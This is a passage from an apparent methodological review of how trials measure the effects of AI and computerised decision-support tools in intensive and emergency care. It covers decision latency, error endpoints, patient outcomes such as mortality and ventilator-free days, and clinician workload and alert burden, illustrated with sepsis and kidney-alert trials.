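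Studies differ widely in when they start timing treatment, so "treated within an hour" can mean different things in two studies. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, lists the starting points of 22 studies that set time limits for treatment. Nine measured from arrival in the emergency department, six from triage, two from the first set of vital signs and only one from the alert.

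Starting the clock at arrival is reasonable in an emergency department, because patients generally come in with the illness. It is of little use in intensive care, where a patient may develop sepsis on the sixth day, so it is usually better to start when the score crosses a silent threshold. This can still bias a trial that randomises whole units, because nurses on units with the tool may measure blood pressure more often. The score may then cross its threshold sooner, which starts the clock earlier and makes the response look slower. If the trial compares two different tools, their thresholds will identify different patients at different times. The clock should then start at an event that depends on neither tool, such as the first of two consecutive low blood pressure readings taken on a fixed schedule.

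### Patients who never receive the treatment

Some patients die before treatment, turn out not to need it, go home or move to another hospital. If researchers leave them out and report the median time to treatment only among treated patients, the slower group can appear faster.

Median time to antibiotics among treated patients can mislead when a tool changes how many patients are treated. For example, five patients with sepsis might have scores that cross the threshold. Without the tool, three of them receive antibiotics, after one, two and three hours, and doctors miss the other two. The median is two hours. With the tool, the first three receive antibiotics at the same times, and the other two receive them after five and six hours. The median is now three hours, so the tool seems to have caused a delay, although its only effect was to get two more patients treated. Conversely, if all five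 were treated at these times without a tool, a tool that led doctors to miss the two slowest would seem to save an hour.

Researchers can avoid this by keeping all five patients in the denominator and reporting the share treated by each time point. That share is 60% in both arms by three hours, but by six hours it is 100% with the tool and still 60% without it.

Researchers also have to decide how to handle patients who leave observation before treatment. If an untreated patient moves to another hospital after two hours, the researchers know only that treatment had not started by then, which statisticians call censoring. The common Kaplan–Meier method assumes that censored patients would have gone on to receive treatment at the same rate as those who stayed. That may be reasonable for transfers, but patients who die cannot receive treatment later. Suppose two of ten patients die untreated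 in the first hour and four of the remaining eight receive antibiotics in the second, so 40% of the original ten receive treatment. Counting the deaths as censored gives a Kaplan–Meier estimate of 50%. A cumulative incidence estimate gives the correct 40% because it treats death as a competing event that rules out later treatment.

Decision time is harder to measure for patients who rightly go untreated. A doctor who examines a flagged patient, rules out infection and withholds antibiotics has made a decision, possibly a fast and good one, but the record may contain no time for it. Counting that patient as an endless delay would penalise good judgement. A trial could ask clinicians in both arms to record decisions not to treat. Alternatively, assessors blinded to trial arm could judge afterwards which patients were infected, and the trial could report treatment times for those patients separately.

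### DeepSeek-R1 on 48 difficult cases

Vignette studies avoid most of these problems because every participant starts with the same information and finishes with an answer. Wu, Huang and He (2025), in *A large language model improves clinicians’ diagnostic performance*, timed 32 intensive care residents as they worked on published cases that were hard to diagnose. The researchers randomly assigned 16 residents to each arm, balancing the arms by years of experience. They then distributed the same 48 cases at random within each arm, so one resident in each arm diagnosed each case. Residents handled one to five cases each, with an average of three. Both arms could search the medical literature, and one arm also received an answer from the language model DeepSeek-R1.

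| | Without DeepSeek-R1 | With DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per case | 1,920 seconds (32 minutes) | 972 seconds (about 16 minutes) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 13 of 48 (27%) | 28 of 48 (58%) |

The residents with the model were faster and more accurate, so there is no sign that speed came at the expense of accuracy. The analysis did not account for the 48 answers in each arm coming from only 16 people, but both differences are large enough that correcting for this probably wouldn't overturn them.

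The model alone got 29 cases right, one more than the residents who had its answers. Some of the time saved may therefore have come from residents reading and accepting a good answer. Doctors can accept a wrong answer just as quickly, and Wu and colleagues did not report separate times for the cases the model got wrong.

Newer models have overtaken DeepSeek-R1 since its release in January 2025, so a resident using a current model might well do better, but the timing would be no more informative about an intensive care unit. The researchers had already condensed each patient's history, examination and test results into a summary, entered it with a standard prompt and handed over the model's reply, which took a median of 48 seconds. On a unit, a doctor would first have to collect the facts from several systems, and some results might not be back yet.

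A faster diagnosis may also leave the treatment unchanged. One of the cases was a 37-year-old man with leptospirosis, a bacterial infection. By the end of the case description, he was already receiving several antibiotics, including doxycycline, which treats leptospirosis. His doctors would still have wanted the diagnosis, but reaching it 16 minutes sooner would not have brought forward his first dose of an effective drug. Most decisions in intensive care also take much less time than these diagnoses, so a saving of 16 minutes applies only to occasional difficult cases.

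### Two trials of faster antibiotics

Most evidence on speed from live use comes from emergency departments. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, tested a sepsis model at a hospital in Cleveland, Ohio. When a patient in the intervention arm crossed the risk threshold, a flag appeared in the health record and the system notified a pharmacist. Among 598 patients, the median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in this arm and 3.0 hours with standard care (p = 0.039).

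*Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021), the lead researcher's presentation of the results, breaks this time into steps. The alert ran silently in the standard care arm, so both arms had an alert time. The median time from alert to order was 0.6 hours with the flag and 1.4 hours without it. The median time from order to dose was 0.4 hours with the flag and 0.7 hours without it. The trial tested the flag and pharmacist involvement together, so it can't separate their effects. A pharmacist could plausibly have shortened the second step, and a hospital that installed the flag without involving pharmacists might save less time.

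The alert also could not have sped up treatment for many patients. During a nine-month silent run before the trial, it fired before antibiotics in only 53.6% of cases.

Roughly 30% of the trial's patients received no antibiotics, and the published times to treatment must leave them out. The upper quartile, the time by which three-quarters of patients have had the drug, was 4.7 hours in the intervention arm and 5.5 hours in the other. If the times covered all patients, there would be no upper quartile, because fewer than three-quarters received antibiotics. Leaving out the untreated patients probably causes little bias, since the share treated was almost the same in both arms (68% and 70%).

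The system assigned patients by the last digit of an internal identification number, which is predictable, unlike a random list. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026), rated the trial at low risk of bias but marked down another trial for a similar method. The software picked out patients automatically, so staff had little opportunity to steer anyone into a particular arm.

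Taj and colleagues also describe a trial by Kijpaisalratana and colleagues (2024) in a Thai hospital's emergency department. Each shift used either a machine-learning sepsis alert on a shared screen or a conventional rule-based alert. The trial measured time from triage.

| | Conventional alert (318 patients) | Machine-learning alert (256 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics within one hour | 60.1% | 68.4% |
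| Antibiotics within three hours | 89.0% | 94.5% |
| Median time to antibiotics | 50 minutes | 46 minutes |

The gain at one hour looks more impressive than the four-minute change in the median, but a small shift could produce both if many patients had been treated just after the hour. A cut-off can exaggerate the importance of such a shift, since a patient treated at 58 minutes is unlikely to do noticeably better than one treated at 62. The improvement at three hours may mean more, because it suggests that fewer patients waited a very long time.

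This trial is weaker evidence than the one in Cleveland. Taj and colleagues raise concerns about the unequal groups and about staff knowing which alert was in use. The published p-value for the one-hour result, 0.04, also matches that of an ordinary test that treats all 574 patients as independent. A test that allowed for the similarity of patients on the same shift would probably give a weaker result, which might not be significant.

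### Why intensive care may be different

Patients arrive in an emergency department without a diagnosis, and an alert can identify one in a crowded waiting room who needs urgent care. In intensive care, a nurse is already watching each patient closely, so an alert is less likely to detect an illness that nobody has noticed. Many patients are also on antibiotics already, so the decision is whether to change the drug, and time to the first dose no longer measures how quickly clinicians make it. Low blood pressure, fever and failing organs have many causes besides infection in these patients, which makes false alarms more likely and a quick response harder to justify.

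Delays may also occur after the doctor has placed the order, and a sepsis alert would not fix those. *Attention to electronic prescription process improves time to first-dose antibiotics* (Wan, Gonzalez Bermejo and colleagues, 2011) describes a 30-bed intensive care unit in London that changed its prescribing software so that new antibiotic orders automatically included an immediate dose.

Up to 40% of the patients in the Cleveland trial later went to intensive care, but the decision to give antibiotics usually came within hours of arrival. The trial therefore provides some evidence about patients on their way to intensive care, but very little about those who become septic there. Taj and colleagues excluded closed intensive care units from their review. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, which pooled 36 mostly non-randomised studies, found that alerts had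 a smaller and less certain effect on deaths in intensive care than in emergency departments.

### When speed helps and when it does harm

The case for faster decisions is strongest in septic shock. *Machine Learning Model to Identify Sepsis Patients in the Emergency Department* cites research in which survival fell by 7.6% with each hour that treatment was delayed after blood pressure dropped. It is hard to justify waiting for certainty before treating a patient whose organs are failing when an effective drug is available.

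That figure is observational, though, and such data can mislead. *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments, time to treatment*, a study of 24 Norwegian departments, reported that 13.6% of patients who received antibiotics within an hour died within 30 days, compared with 5.9% of those who received them after two to three hours. This is probably because doctors treat the sickest patients first, and statistical adjustment may not fully correct for that. Trialists therefore can't simply use an observational figure to convert an hour saved in a trial into lives saved.

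The argument against speed is that it can lead to unnecessary treatment of patients who do not have sepsis. Todd, Euden and colleagues (2026) state in *Procalcitonin testing combined with NEWS2 evaluation compared with usual care* that up to 30% of patients first managed as having sepsis in emergency departments leave hospital without a diagnosis of infection. Unnecessary antibiotics expose these patients to drug reactions and *C. difficile* and add to antibiotic resistance. Tarabichi gives a precedent in pneumonia, where a proposal to judge hospitals on how quickly they gave antibiotics led to misdiagnosis and overuse. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign allows more time for antibiotics in possible sepsis without shock, which reflects the same trade-off between speed and unnecessary treatment.

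A unit could cut its latency to almost nothing by giving antibiotics to every patient with an alert. In the silent run in Cleveland, only 27% of alerts were for patients with a suspected infection who went on to die or spend three days in intensive care. Some of the rest will have had milder infections, but treating them all immediately would have given many patients antibiotics they did not need.

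Patient outcomes can also improve without faster decisions. In a trial that did not involve AI, Todd and colleagues tested a blood marker of bacterial infection in 20 British emergency departments. About 48% of patients in each arm had started antibiotics by three hours, yet fewer patients died in the arm with the test, and the researchers could not explain why. Time to antibiotics would have been a poor substitute for patient outcomes in that trial.

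### What to report alongside latency

Trialists use the term balancing measures for outcomes that could get worse while the main one improves. These are some that suit a trial of decision latency:

| Balancing measure | What it can reveal | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the reference standard | Faster but worse decisions | Assessors should not know the arm |
| Antibiotics given to uninfected patients | Speed gained by treating almost everyone | Infection can remain uncertain even afterwards |
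| Treatments stopped or reversed within a set time | Hasty starts | Stopping early can also be good practice |
| *C. difficile*, drug reactions and fluid overload | Harm from extra treatment | Small trials will miss rare harms |
| Waiting times of patients without an alert | Attention taken from other patients | The clock needs a start that doesn't depend on an alert |

The paging trial reported two measures of this kind. Doctors stopped antibiotics early for 35.1% of patients in the paging arm and 33.4% in the other, and cultures were negative for 69.0% and 68.2%. These figures do not suggest that the extra treatment went mainly to uninfected patients, though a negative culture does not rule out infection. In the Cleveland trial, antibiotic use, the volume of fluid given and *C. difficile* diagnoses did not differ significantly between arms. But with fewer than 300 patients in the intervention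 arm, the trial could easily have missed a rise in *C. difficile*.

Researchers can also combine speed and accuracy in one endpoint, the share of all decisions that are complete and correct by a given time, so that a fast but wrong decision doesn't count. Suppose doctors with a tool answer every case within ten minutes and get 50% right, while doctors without it take between 20 and 40 minutes and get 60% right. At 15 minutes, the share is 50% with the tool and zero without it, but by one hour the share without it has risen to 60%. The 15-minute result is more relevant for a patient in shock, and the one-hour result for a stable patient with a puzzling illness. Because the choice of time can change which group does better, researchers should make it before they see the results.

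## Does the tool reduce errors, and do patients benefit?

Researchers must define the right decision before they can count errors. Experienced intensive care doctors often disagree about what it is, so the same decision can count as correct in one trial and wrong in another.

### Deciding what counts as an error

A trial can judge a decision by the patient's outcome. This works fairly well for a diagnosis, because a later culture or scan may show whether it was correct, but badly for treatment. If fluid would help 80% of patients in a given state and a vasopressor would help 60%, the doctor should give fluid. Scoring by outcome would still count fluid as an error in 20% of cases, and would count the vasopressor as correct in 60% if a doctor always chose it.

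Researchers can also check whether the clinician followed a guideline. American hospitals score sepsis care this way with SEP-1, the standard used in Boussina and colleagues' trial of feedback to emergency physicians. It includes antibiotics within three hours, blood cultures and rapid fluids. The measure has 63 steps, and Boussina and colleagues describe poor agreement between the people who apply it. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* likewise notes that scoring requires a complex chart review and some subjective judgement.

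Care can fail the SEP-1 sepsis standard and still be good. For example, a doctor who holds back antibiotics while checking whether a heart attack explains a patient's low blood pressure may fail the standard but be right to wait. CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* describes an analysis of 590 patients at four American teaching hospitals. Mortality was 11.9% among patients whose care met SEP-1 and 16.1% among the others, but the others were older, more often in shock, and more often had another acute illness that needed attention at the same time. After adjustment for such differences, the odds ratio for death with compliant care was 1.08 (95% interval 0.61 to 1.91), which shows no sign of a benefit.

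Decisions can also be compared with what clinicians usually do. David Huang's trial *Real-time NOMA Evaluation* is testing software that flags "outlier" decisions in the intensive care units of two Pittsburgh hospitals. The planned enrolment is 3,000 patients, and the alerts will be shown in only one arm. An outlier may be a slip, such as a misplaced decimal point, or a sensible response to an unusual patient. A mistake that everyone on the unit makes would not count as an outlier.

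Where no test or guideline settles the matter, researchers turn to expert panels, as Sivaraman and colleagues did for their sepsis vignettes. Panel members should score each case separately before discussing it, so that the team can measure how far they agree. Raw agreement makes them look more reliable than they are. If two reviewers each find an error in 20% of patients and give the same verdict on 80%, that sounds respectable, but two people guessing at those rates would agree on 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

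kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is 0.12 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing.

Unreliable scoring can hide a real benefit even when reviewers favour neither arm. Suppose a tool reduces the true share of patients with an error from 30% to 20%. Reviewers correctly identify 70% of the patients with an error but wrongly report an error in 10% of those without one. They will therefore report errors in 28% and 22% of patients, a difference of six percentage points instead of ten. The trial then needs about 810 patients per arm instead of 290.

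A simple count of errors also gives a late blood test the same weight as a fatal overdose. A tool that prevents ten late tests and causes one fatal overdose reduces the count by nine. If each late test has a weight of 1 and the overdose a weight of 25, the weighted total rises by 15. If the overdose has a weight of 5, the total falls by 5. The weights are a value judgement, so researchers should fix them before the trial and also report the number of errors at each level of severity.

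### How the count can mislead

Some studies report how often doctors agreed with the tool, which does not measure how often they were right. If the tool is right in 70 of 100 cases and doctors working alone are right in 75, doctors who start following every recommendation will raise agreement to 100% but lower their accuracy to 70%. Agreement can also be mistaken for accuracy if the tool's advice has influenced the expert panel judging the decisions, because doctors who follow the tool will then score well even when it is wrong.

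Reviewers who know which arm a patient was in may also judge one arm more leniently. In Boussina and colleagues' trial, three members of the study team reviewed the cases before the final decision on compliance. One of them, a doctor, also phoned some physicians in the feedback arm about cases that had failed, so at least one reviewer could have recognised patients from that arm.

Documentation is probably a bigger problem in that trial. Under SEP-1, patients should receive 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight, but a doctor can give less after writing down a reason, such as heart failure. In the feedback arm, 1.7% of patients failed this item, compared with 13.2% in the other arm. This 11.5-point gap is nearly as large as the 12.8-point gap in overall compliance. The emails to physicians explained how to improve their care or their notes, and the share of patients who received the full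 volume was not significantly higher in the feedback arm. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that better notes may explain part of the result.

If the arm using the tool has fuller records, it may also appear to have more errors, because reviewers can find an error only if the record contains enough information to reveal it.

### A trial with errors as its primary endpoint

*Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes* (POC-AI-ICU) is a trial planned by the MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup. It will test ChatGPT-5 in 1,000 intensive care patients, starting at two community hospitals in Massachusetts. Staff will remove identifying details from each patient's admission notes and results, then submit them to the model. The model will return a diagnosis, suggested treatments and a ranked list of up to five possible conditions. The admitting team will see this reply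 in only one arm of the trial.

A fuller copy of the registry entry, *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes*, defines the primary endpoint as the share of patients with at least one "clinically important diagnostic or therapeutic error" between admission and day seven, or discharge from intensive care if sooner. Its examples are a missed or delayed critical diagnosis and a major departure from guidelines that could cause harm. A panel blinded to each patient's trial arm will review the charts for errors.

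This is a better endpoint than agreement with the model, and it ignores trivial errors. But the treating doctors know the trial arm, and their notes may reveal it to reviewers. A doctor might also copy the model's list of possible conditions into the admission note, and a reviewer could then conclude that the team had considered a diagnosis that nobody pursued.

The yes-or-no endpoint also counts a patient with five serious errors the same as a patient with one, so it would show no improvement if a tool prevented four of the five. Patients who leave or die on day two have less time to suffer an error than those who stay all week. A tool that shortened stays, through either earlier discharge or earlier death, would therefore reduce the proportion of patients with an error without improving any decision.

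The model gives its advice at admission, but the panel counts errors for up to a week, including many that the advice could not have prevented. The trial also excludes patients whose essential information is missing at admission, although these may be the patients doctors most want help with and the ones a language model is most likely to mislead them about.

If 30% of patients under standard care have an error, 500 patients per arm would give 80% power to detect a fall to about 22%. That seems possible for a good tool. The trial also records deaths within 90 days, but if 20% of patients die under standard care, it would have 80% power only for a fall to about 13%. The registry entry doesn't specify how many reviewers will read each chart or how they will settle disagreements, and both could affect the error result.

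The trial was due to start on 31 December 2025, but the registry still listed it as not yet recruiting on 19 May 2026. The workgroup expects to finish collecting data on the primary endpoint in December 2028. By then ChatGPT-5 will be more than three years old, so the result may be a poor guide to the models hospitals are using.

### Measuring what happens to patients

Death is the simplest patient outcome to score, because no panel has to judge it. Researchers should count deaths at a fixed time, such as 90 days after admission, since deaths in hospital can fall merely because more dying patients leave for a hospice. As described earlier, however, a trial needs thousands of patients to detect a realistic change in mortality.

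Length of stay matters to patients and hospitals, but early deaths shorten the average and can make a harmful result look good. Suppose ten patients are treated without a tool. Two die on day two, and the other eight each spend three days on a ventilator and go home after ten days. With the tool, those eight do the same and the other two also survive, but they need 12 days on a ventilator and 20 in hospital. The average stay rises from 8.4 to 12 days because two more patients survived.

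| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average days in hospital | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| Average days in hospital, survivors only | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Average ventilator-free days, out of 28 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| Average days alive and out of hospital, out of 90 | 64 | 78 |

The tool saved two lives and appears to have lengthened the average stay by 3.6 days. Excluding the patients who died would still leave the comparison of stays biased, because the tool changed who survived. The trial of prompts in 17 American intensive care units, described earlier, avoided this bias by counting deaths as very long stays.

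Organ-support-free days combine survival with recovery. For ventilation, researchers usually count the days in the first 28 on which a patient is alive and breathing unaided, and score anyone who dies in that period as zero. A trial can then detect faster recovery among survivors as well as fewer deaths. But a patient who dies on day two and one who is still on a ventilator on day 28 both score zero. Faster recovery among survivors can also mask a rise in deaths, so researchers need to report deaths separately.

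The number of days alive and out of hospital, often counted over 90 days, also reflects readmissions and deaths after discharge, so it is useful for checking whether a tool might lead clinicians to discharge patients too early. However, researchers have to follow patients after they leave, and the measure doesn't distinguish patients who are too ill to go home from those waiting in hospital for a nursing-home place.

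### Ten trials, two with fewer deaths

*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviews the randomised trials published up to November 2025. It covers ten trials with about 100,000 patients in total, five testing AI and five testing other computerised decision support. Eight trials improved at least one process measure, such as how early staff recognised deterioration or how closely they followed a protocol. Two reported lower mortality, but most found no consistent effect on clinical outcomes.

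The figure of eight out of ten is weaker evidence than it appears, because a trial with many process measures has a good chance of improving at least one by luck. The figure of two out of ten may understate the benefit to patients, since a trial with too few patients can miss a worthwhile fall in deaths. The review is better evidence that researchers have rarely shown a benefit to patients than that no benefit exists.

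The review's abstract describes the two positive trials only as tests of a sepsis prediction model and a machine-learning early-warning system. The early-warning system could be CONCERN, which uses nurses' record-keeping and whose trial also reported fewer deaths. The sepsis model is probably an algorithm from the company Dascena, which two intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, tested between December 2016 and February 2017.

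### A sepsis algorithm that seemed to halve mortality

Dascena's algorithm calculated a risk score every hour, mainly from vital signs. When the score passed a threshold, the nurse in charge of the shift received a phone call. The hospital's older, rule-based sepsis detector ran in both arms. A computer randomised 142 patients individually.

In the algorithm arm, 6 of 67 patients (9.0%) died in hospital, compared with 16 of 75 (21.3%) in the other arm, an absolute reduction of 12.4 percentage points and a relative reduction of 58%. The primary outcome, average hospital stay, was 10.3 days with the algorithm and 13.0 days without it.

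The trial had several strengths. Nobody could predict which arm a patient would enter, and the investigators counted every patient on the units, whether or not a doctor diagnosed sepsis. Deaths among the sickest patients can't explain the shorter average stay in the algorithm arm, because fewer patients died in that arm.

The statistical evidence is much weaker than the headline result. The investigators used one-sided tests, which look only for benefit and halve the p-value when the result is in the hoped-for direction. With an ordinary two-sided test, the p-value for length of stay rises from 0.042 to about 0.08, so the primary outcome is no longer significant. For deaths it rises from 0.018 to about 0.04, and an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives 0.06. The 95% interval for the fall in mortality runs from about 1 to 24 percentage points. The trial was also far too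 small to reliably detect the 1.5-day reduction in stay it was designed to detect, which would have taken about 590 patients per arm given how much stays varied between these patients.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain. The algorithm arm had about eight fewer deaths than it would have had if mortality had been the same in both arms. Patients in that arm who received antibiotics got them an average of 2.76 hours sooner. Only one patient there was diagnosed with septic shock. Even if all 22 with any sepsis diagnosis had been in septic shock, and each hour saved had raised their survival by 7.6 percentage points (the observational figure quoted earlier), earlier treatment would have saved only four or five lives.

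Deaths were also less common in the algorithm arm among patients with no sepsis diagnosis (3 of 45, compared with 8 of 55 in the control arm). Sepsis diagnoses were slightly more common in the algorithm arm, which makes it less likely that the algorithm reduced these deaths by preventing sepsis. A chance difference in how ill the two groups were seems a likelier explanation for at least part of the result.

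Staff learned which trial arm a patient was in when the phone rang, and may have watched that patient more closely. All five investigators also had financial ties to Dascena, two as employees and three through research grants. Neither fact shows that the result is wrong, but the reported 12.4-point fall in mortality is far larger than the average fall of 1.4 percentage points in the 38 intensive care trials that Aberegg and colleagues examined. If the algorithm does save lives, the true effect is probably a small fraction of 12.4 points, and only a much larger trial could detect it.

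### Kidney alerts that changed care but not survival

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a simple rule, not AI, in 6,030 patients at six American hospitals. About a third were in intensive care. Acute kidney injury is an abrupt fall in the kidneys' ability to filter the blood. The software detected it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, and randomly assigned each patient to a visible or a silent alert. The visible alert appeared when a clinician who could write orders opened the patient's record.

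| | Alert visible | Alert silent |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury recorded in the patient's problem list | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Intravenous fluid drip ordered within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Death within 14 days, all hospitals | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Death within 14 days, four teaching hospitals | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Death within 14 days, two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% |

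The alert made staff record the condition more often and slightly changed their treatment, but patients did no better overall. In the non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients died with the alert visible and 33 with it silent, a relative risk of 1.82 (95% interval 1.22 to 2.72).

Two findings give good reason to take that excess seriously. Mortality at the non-teaching hospitals had also been 8.6% two years before the trial, so mortality in the silent arm was not unusually low. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the relative risk to 1.58 but did not remove the excess.

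However, Wilson and colleagues grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. Their planned comparison across all six hospitals gave only borderline evidence that the alert's effect on deaths varied (p = 0.05). Overall death rates were equal, so a higher death rate with the alert in non-teaching hospitals had to be offset by a lower one in teaching hospitals. The results therefore give nearly as much reason to consider that the alert saved patients in teaching hospitals as to conclude that it killed patients in non-teaching ones. The team examined possible mechanisms, including extra fluid, drug exposure and the number of other alerts, but none explained the deaths. They call the finding hypothesis-generating, which seems right, though they also argue against introducing purely informational alerts of this kind.

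Later evidence on kidney alerts is not much more encouraging. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 12 studies that reported deaths and found a relative risk of death of 0.96 (0.89 to 1.03) with alerts. Patients with alerts were 16% more likely to receive dialysis, a result that Chen and colleagues rate as very uncertain. The increase could mean that more kidneys failed or that doctors treated failing kidneys sooner.

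### Should a process outcome be the primary endpoint?

A tool can help patients only by changing what staff do, so a process outcome is the natural place to look for an effect. An effect on deaths is much harder to detect. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, the paging trial described earlier, reported 28-day mortality of 8.4% with paging and 8.3% without it.

The trial's mortality result does not rule out a real benefit, because paging led to only about one extra patient in 18 receiving the full set of sepsis treatments. Even if full treatment halved those patients' risk of death, overall mortality would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points. A trial would need more than 200,000 patients per arm to detect that, and this one had about 700. Its data are compatible with anything from three fewer deaths per hundred patients to three more. The trial also alternated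 weeks with and without paging instead of randomising them, so staff could have worked out which kind of week it was.

If trials have already shown that a treatment saves lives, a tool that delivers it to more of the right patients shouldn't also have to be shown to reduce mortality. Requiring this would in practice rule out almost every tool that makes a modest improvement. Some evidence suggests that adherence and survival improve together. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found that electronic alerts were associated with better adherence to sepsis treatment and with 22% lower mortality.

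Such associations can mislead. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* notes that seven of ten non-randomised studies of kidney alerts reported better patient outcomes, while the three earlier randomised trials had much less favourable results. SEP-1 compliance seemed to save lives until researchers adjusted for how complex the patients' cases were. If a trial of kidney alerts had measured only orders and records, it would have counted as a success and missed the deaths in the non-teaching hospitals.

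Wilson and colleagues' trial is arguably evidence against a poorly chosen process measure rather than against process measures in general. Acute kidney injury has no proven treatment, as the researchers point out, so there was little reason to expect that recording it more often would save lives. A process measure is easier to defend when it tracks an effective treatment, such as antibiotics for septic shock.

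The strongest argument for measuring survival is that a tool can do harm in ways nobody thought to measure. It may distract a doctor from another patient or prompt unnecessary treatment, and a measure chosen to capture the intended benefit will miss both. Effects on survival are also sometimes large enough to detect. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* cites an American study of 6,848 patients in which the odds of death within 30 days were 38% lower with a decision support tool for pneumonia.

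How far a process outcome can be trusted depends mostly on the evidence for the treatment it measures. Time to an effective antibiotic is a defensible primary endpoint for a septic shock alert, provided that researchers use the time the patient received the dose, not the time of the note about it. They should still count deaths and report how large an increase in deaths their data can exclude. Experts don't agree on the right vasopressor dose, so a model that recommends doses has no comparable process measure, and its developers would have to show that patients do better.

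## How is the effect on clinicians' workload measured?

Workload can mean the time a task takes, the number of interruptions or the mental effort involved, and a tool can change one of these without changing the others. The systematic review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) describes a randomised trial of AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from a recorded conversation. Physicians using one of the scribes reported a significantly lower task load, but the time they spent on notes did not change significantly. In another study in the review, radiologists took longer to read prostate scans with AI (23.1 minutes, versus 15.7 without it) but reported about the same load.

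### Time and interruptions

Electronic record systems log when someone opens a chart, dismisses an alert or signs an order, so researchers can cheaply estimate screen time in both arms of a trial. The logs miss phone calls, conversations and bedside work. They also don't show whether a doctor is reading an open chart or has walked away from it.

An observer can record all of this, but observation is slow. Hieber and colleagues' 456 hours of shadowing covered only five physicians. People may also work differently when someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect).

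The Nursing Activities Score is a measure of nursing work specific to intensive care. It has 23 items, and a score of 100% represents one nurse working full-time with one patient for 24 hours, according to *A Six-Month Observational Study of Nursing Workload*. The score mainly reflects how much care a patient needs, so it is better for checking whether two trial arms had equally demanding patients than for detecting the few minutes a tool adds or saves.

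Researchers usually measure interruptions by counting alerts per patient-day, which is the number of alerts divided by the total days patients spent on the unit. This lets them compare units of different sizes. They should also count alerts per clinician, because a doctor covering 20 patients may receive ten times as many as a nurse looking after two.

A new tool's alerts add to the many that clinicians already receive. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, cite an estimate of about 100 record-system alerts per critical care patient per day. They also cite a hospital system where clinicians spent about 71 hours a month on 53,106 pop-up alerts. That is less than five seconds per alert, but it is unlikely to include the effort of resuming an interrupted task.

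Researchers often report the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss, as a sign of alert fatigue. Khan and Schnipper cite rates as high as 96%. But *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a clinician may override an alert for a good reason, such as a duplicate message or a known exception. A high override rate indicates a problem with either the alert or the response to it, but does not show which one is at fault.

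### How many alerts would a 20-bed unit get?

Suppose a 20-bed unit is always full, and a model checks each patient once per twelve-hour shift for signs that they will deteriorate. The patient goes on to deteriorate after 1% of these checks. The model flags 80% of the patients who will deteriorate (its sensitivity) and raises no alert for 90% of those who won't (its specificity).

Over 100 shifts, the model makes 2,000 checks, 20 of which precede a deterioration. It flags 16 of those 20 and raises false alerts in 198 (10%) of the other 1,980. Staff therefore get 214 alerts, or about two per shift, with roughly 12 false alerts for every true one.

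The same model looks very different if the event is more common or rarer:

| Checks followed by deterioration | True alerts per 100 shifts | False alerts per 100 shifts | Alerts per shift | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 | 180 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 16 | 198 | 2.1 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 200 | 2.0 | 125 |

The number of true alerts changes from row to row, but the number of false alerts hardly does, because nearly all patients are stable in every row. At the lowest rate, the unit would get a true alert about once a month, and a nurse working three of the week's 14 shifts would see one about every five months. That nurse could understandably stop hurrying to the bedside.

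Raising the alert threshold reduces false alerts but increases the number of missed patients. If specificity rose to 99% and sensitivity fell to 60%, the unit in the 1% example would get 12 true alerts and about 20 false ones over 100 shifts. Eight patients instead of four would deteriorate without a warning.

More frequent checks also produce more false alerts. With 90% specificity at every check, a model that checked hourly and alerted after every positive result would produce about 24 false alerts per shift. Developers can limit this with a refractory period after each alert, during which the software can't alert again for the same patient.

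In *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026) calculated a model's alert burden using past records from a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia. The model predicted events such as cardiac arrest and unplanned intubation two hours ahead, with an AUC of 0.95. The records covered 60,251 patient-days and 504 events, or about one event per 120 patient-days. To warn before 80% of events, the model had to issue 0.20 alerts per patient-day, even with a 12-hour refractory period. On a 20-bed unit, that would again be two alerts per shift.

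This works out at about 12,000 alerts for some 400 events, or 30 alerts per event. The number needed to alert, a more common measure, was only about nine because it counts admissions instead of alerts, so a child with ten false alerts counts the same as a child with one. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend reporting alerts per patient-day.

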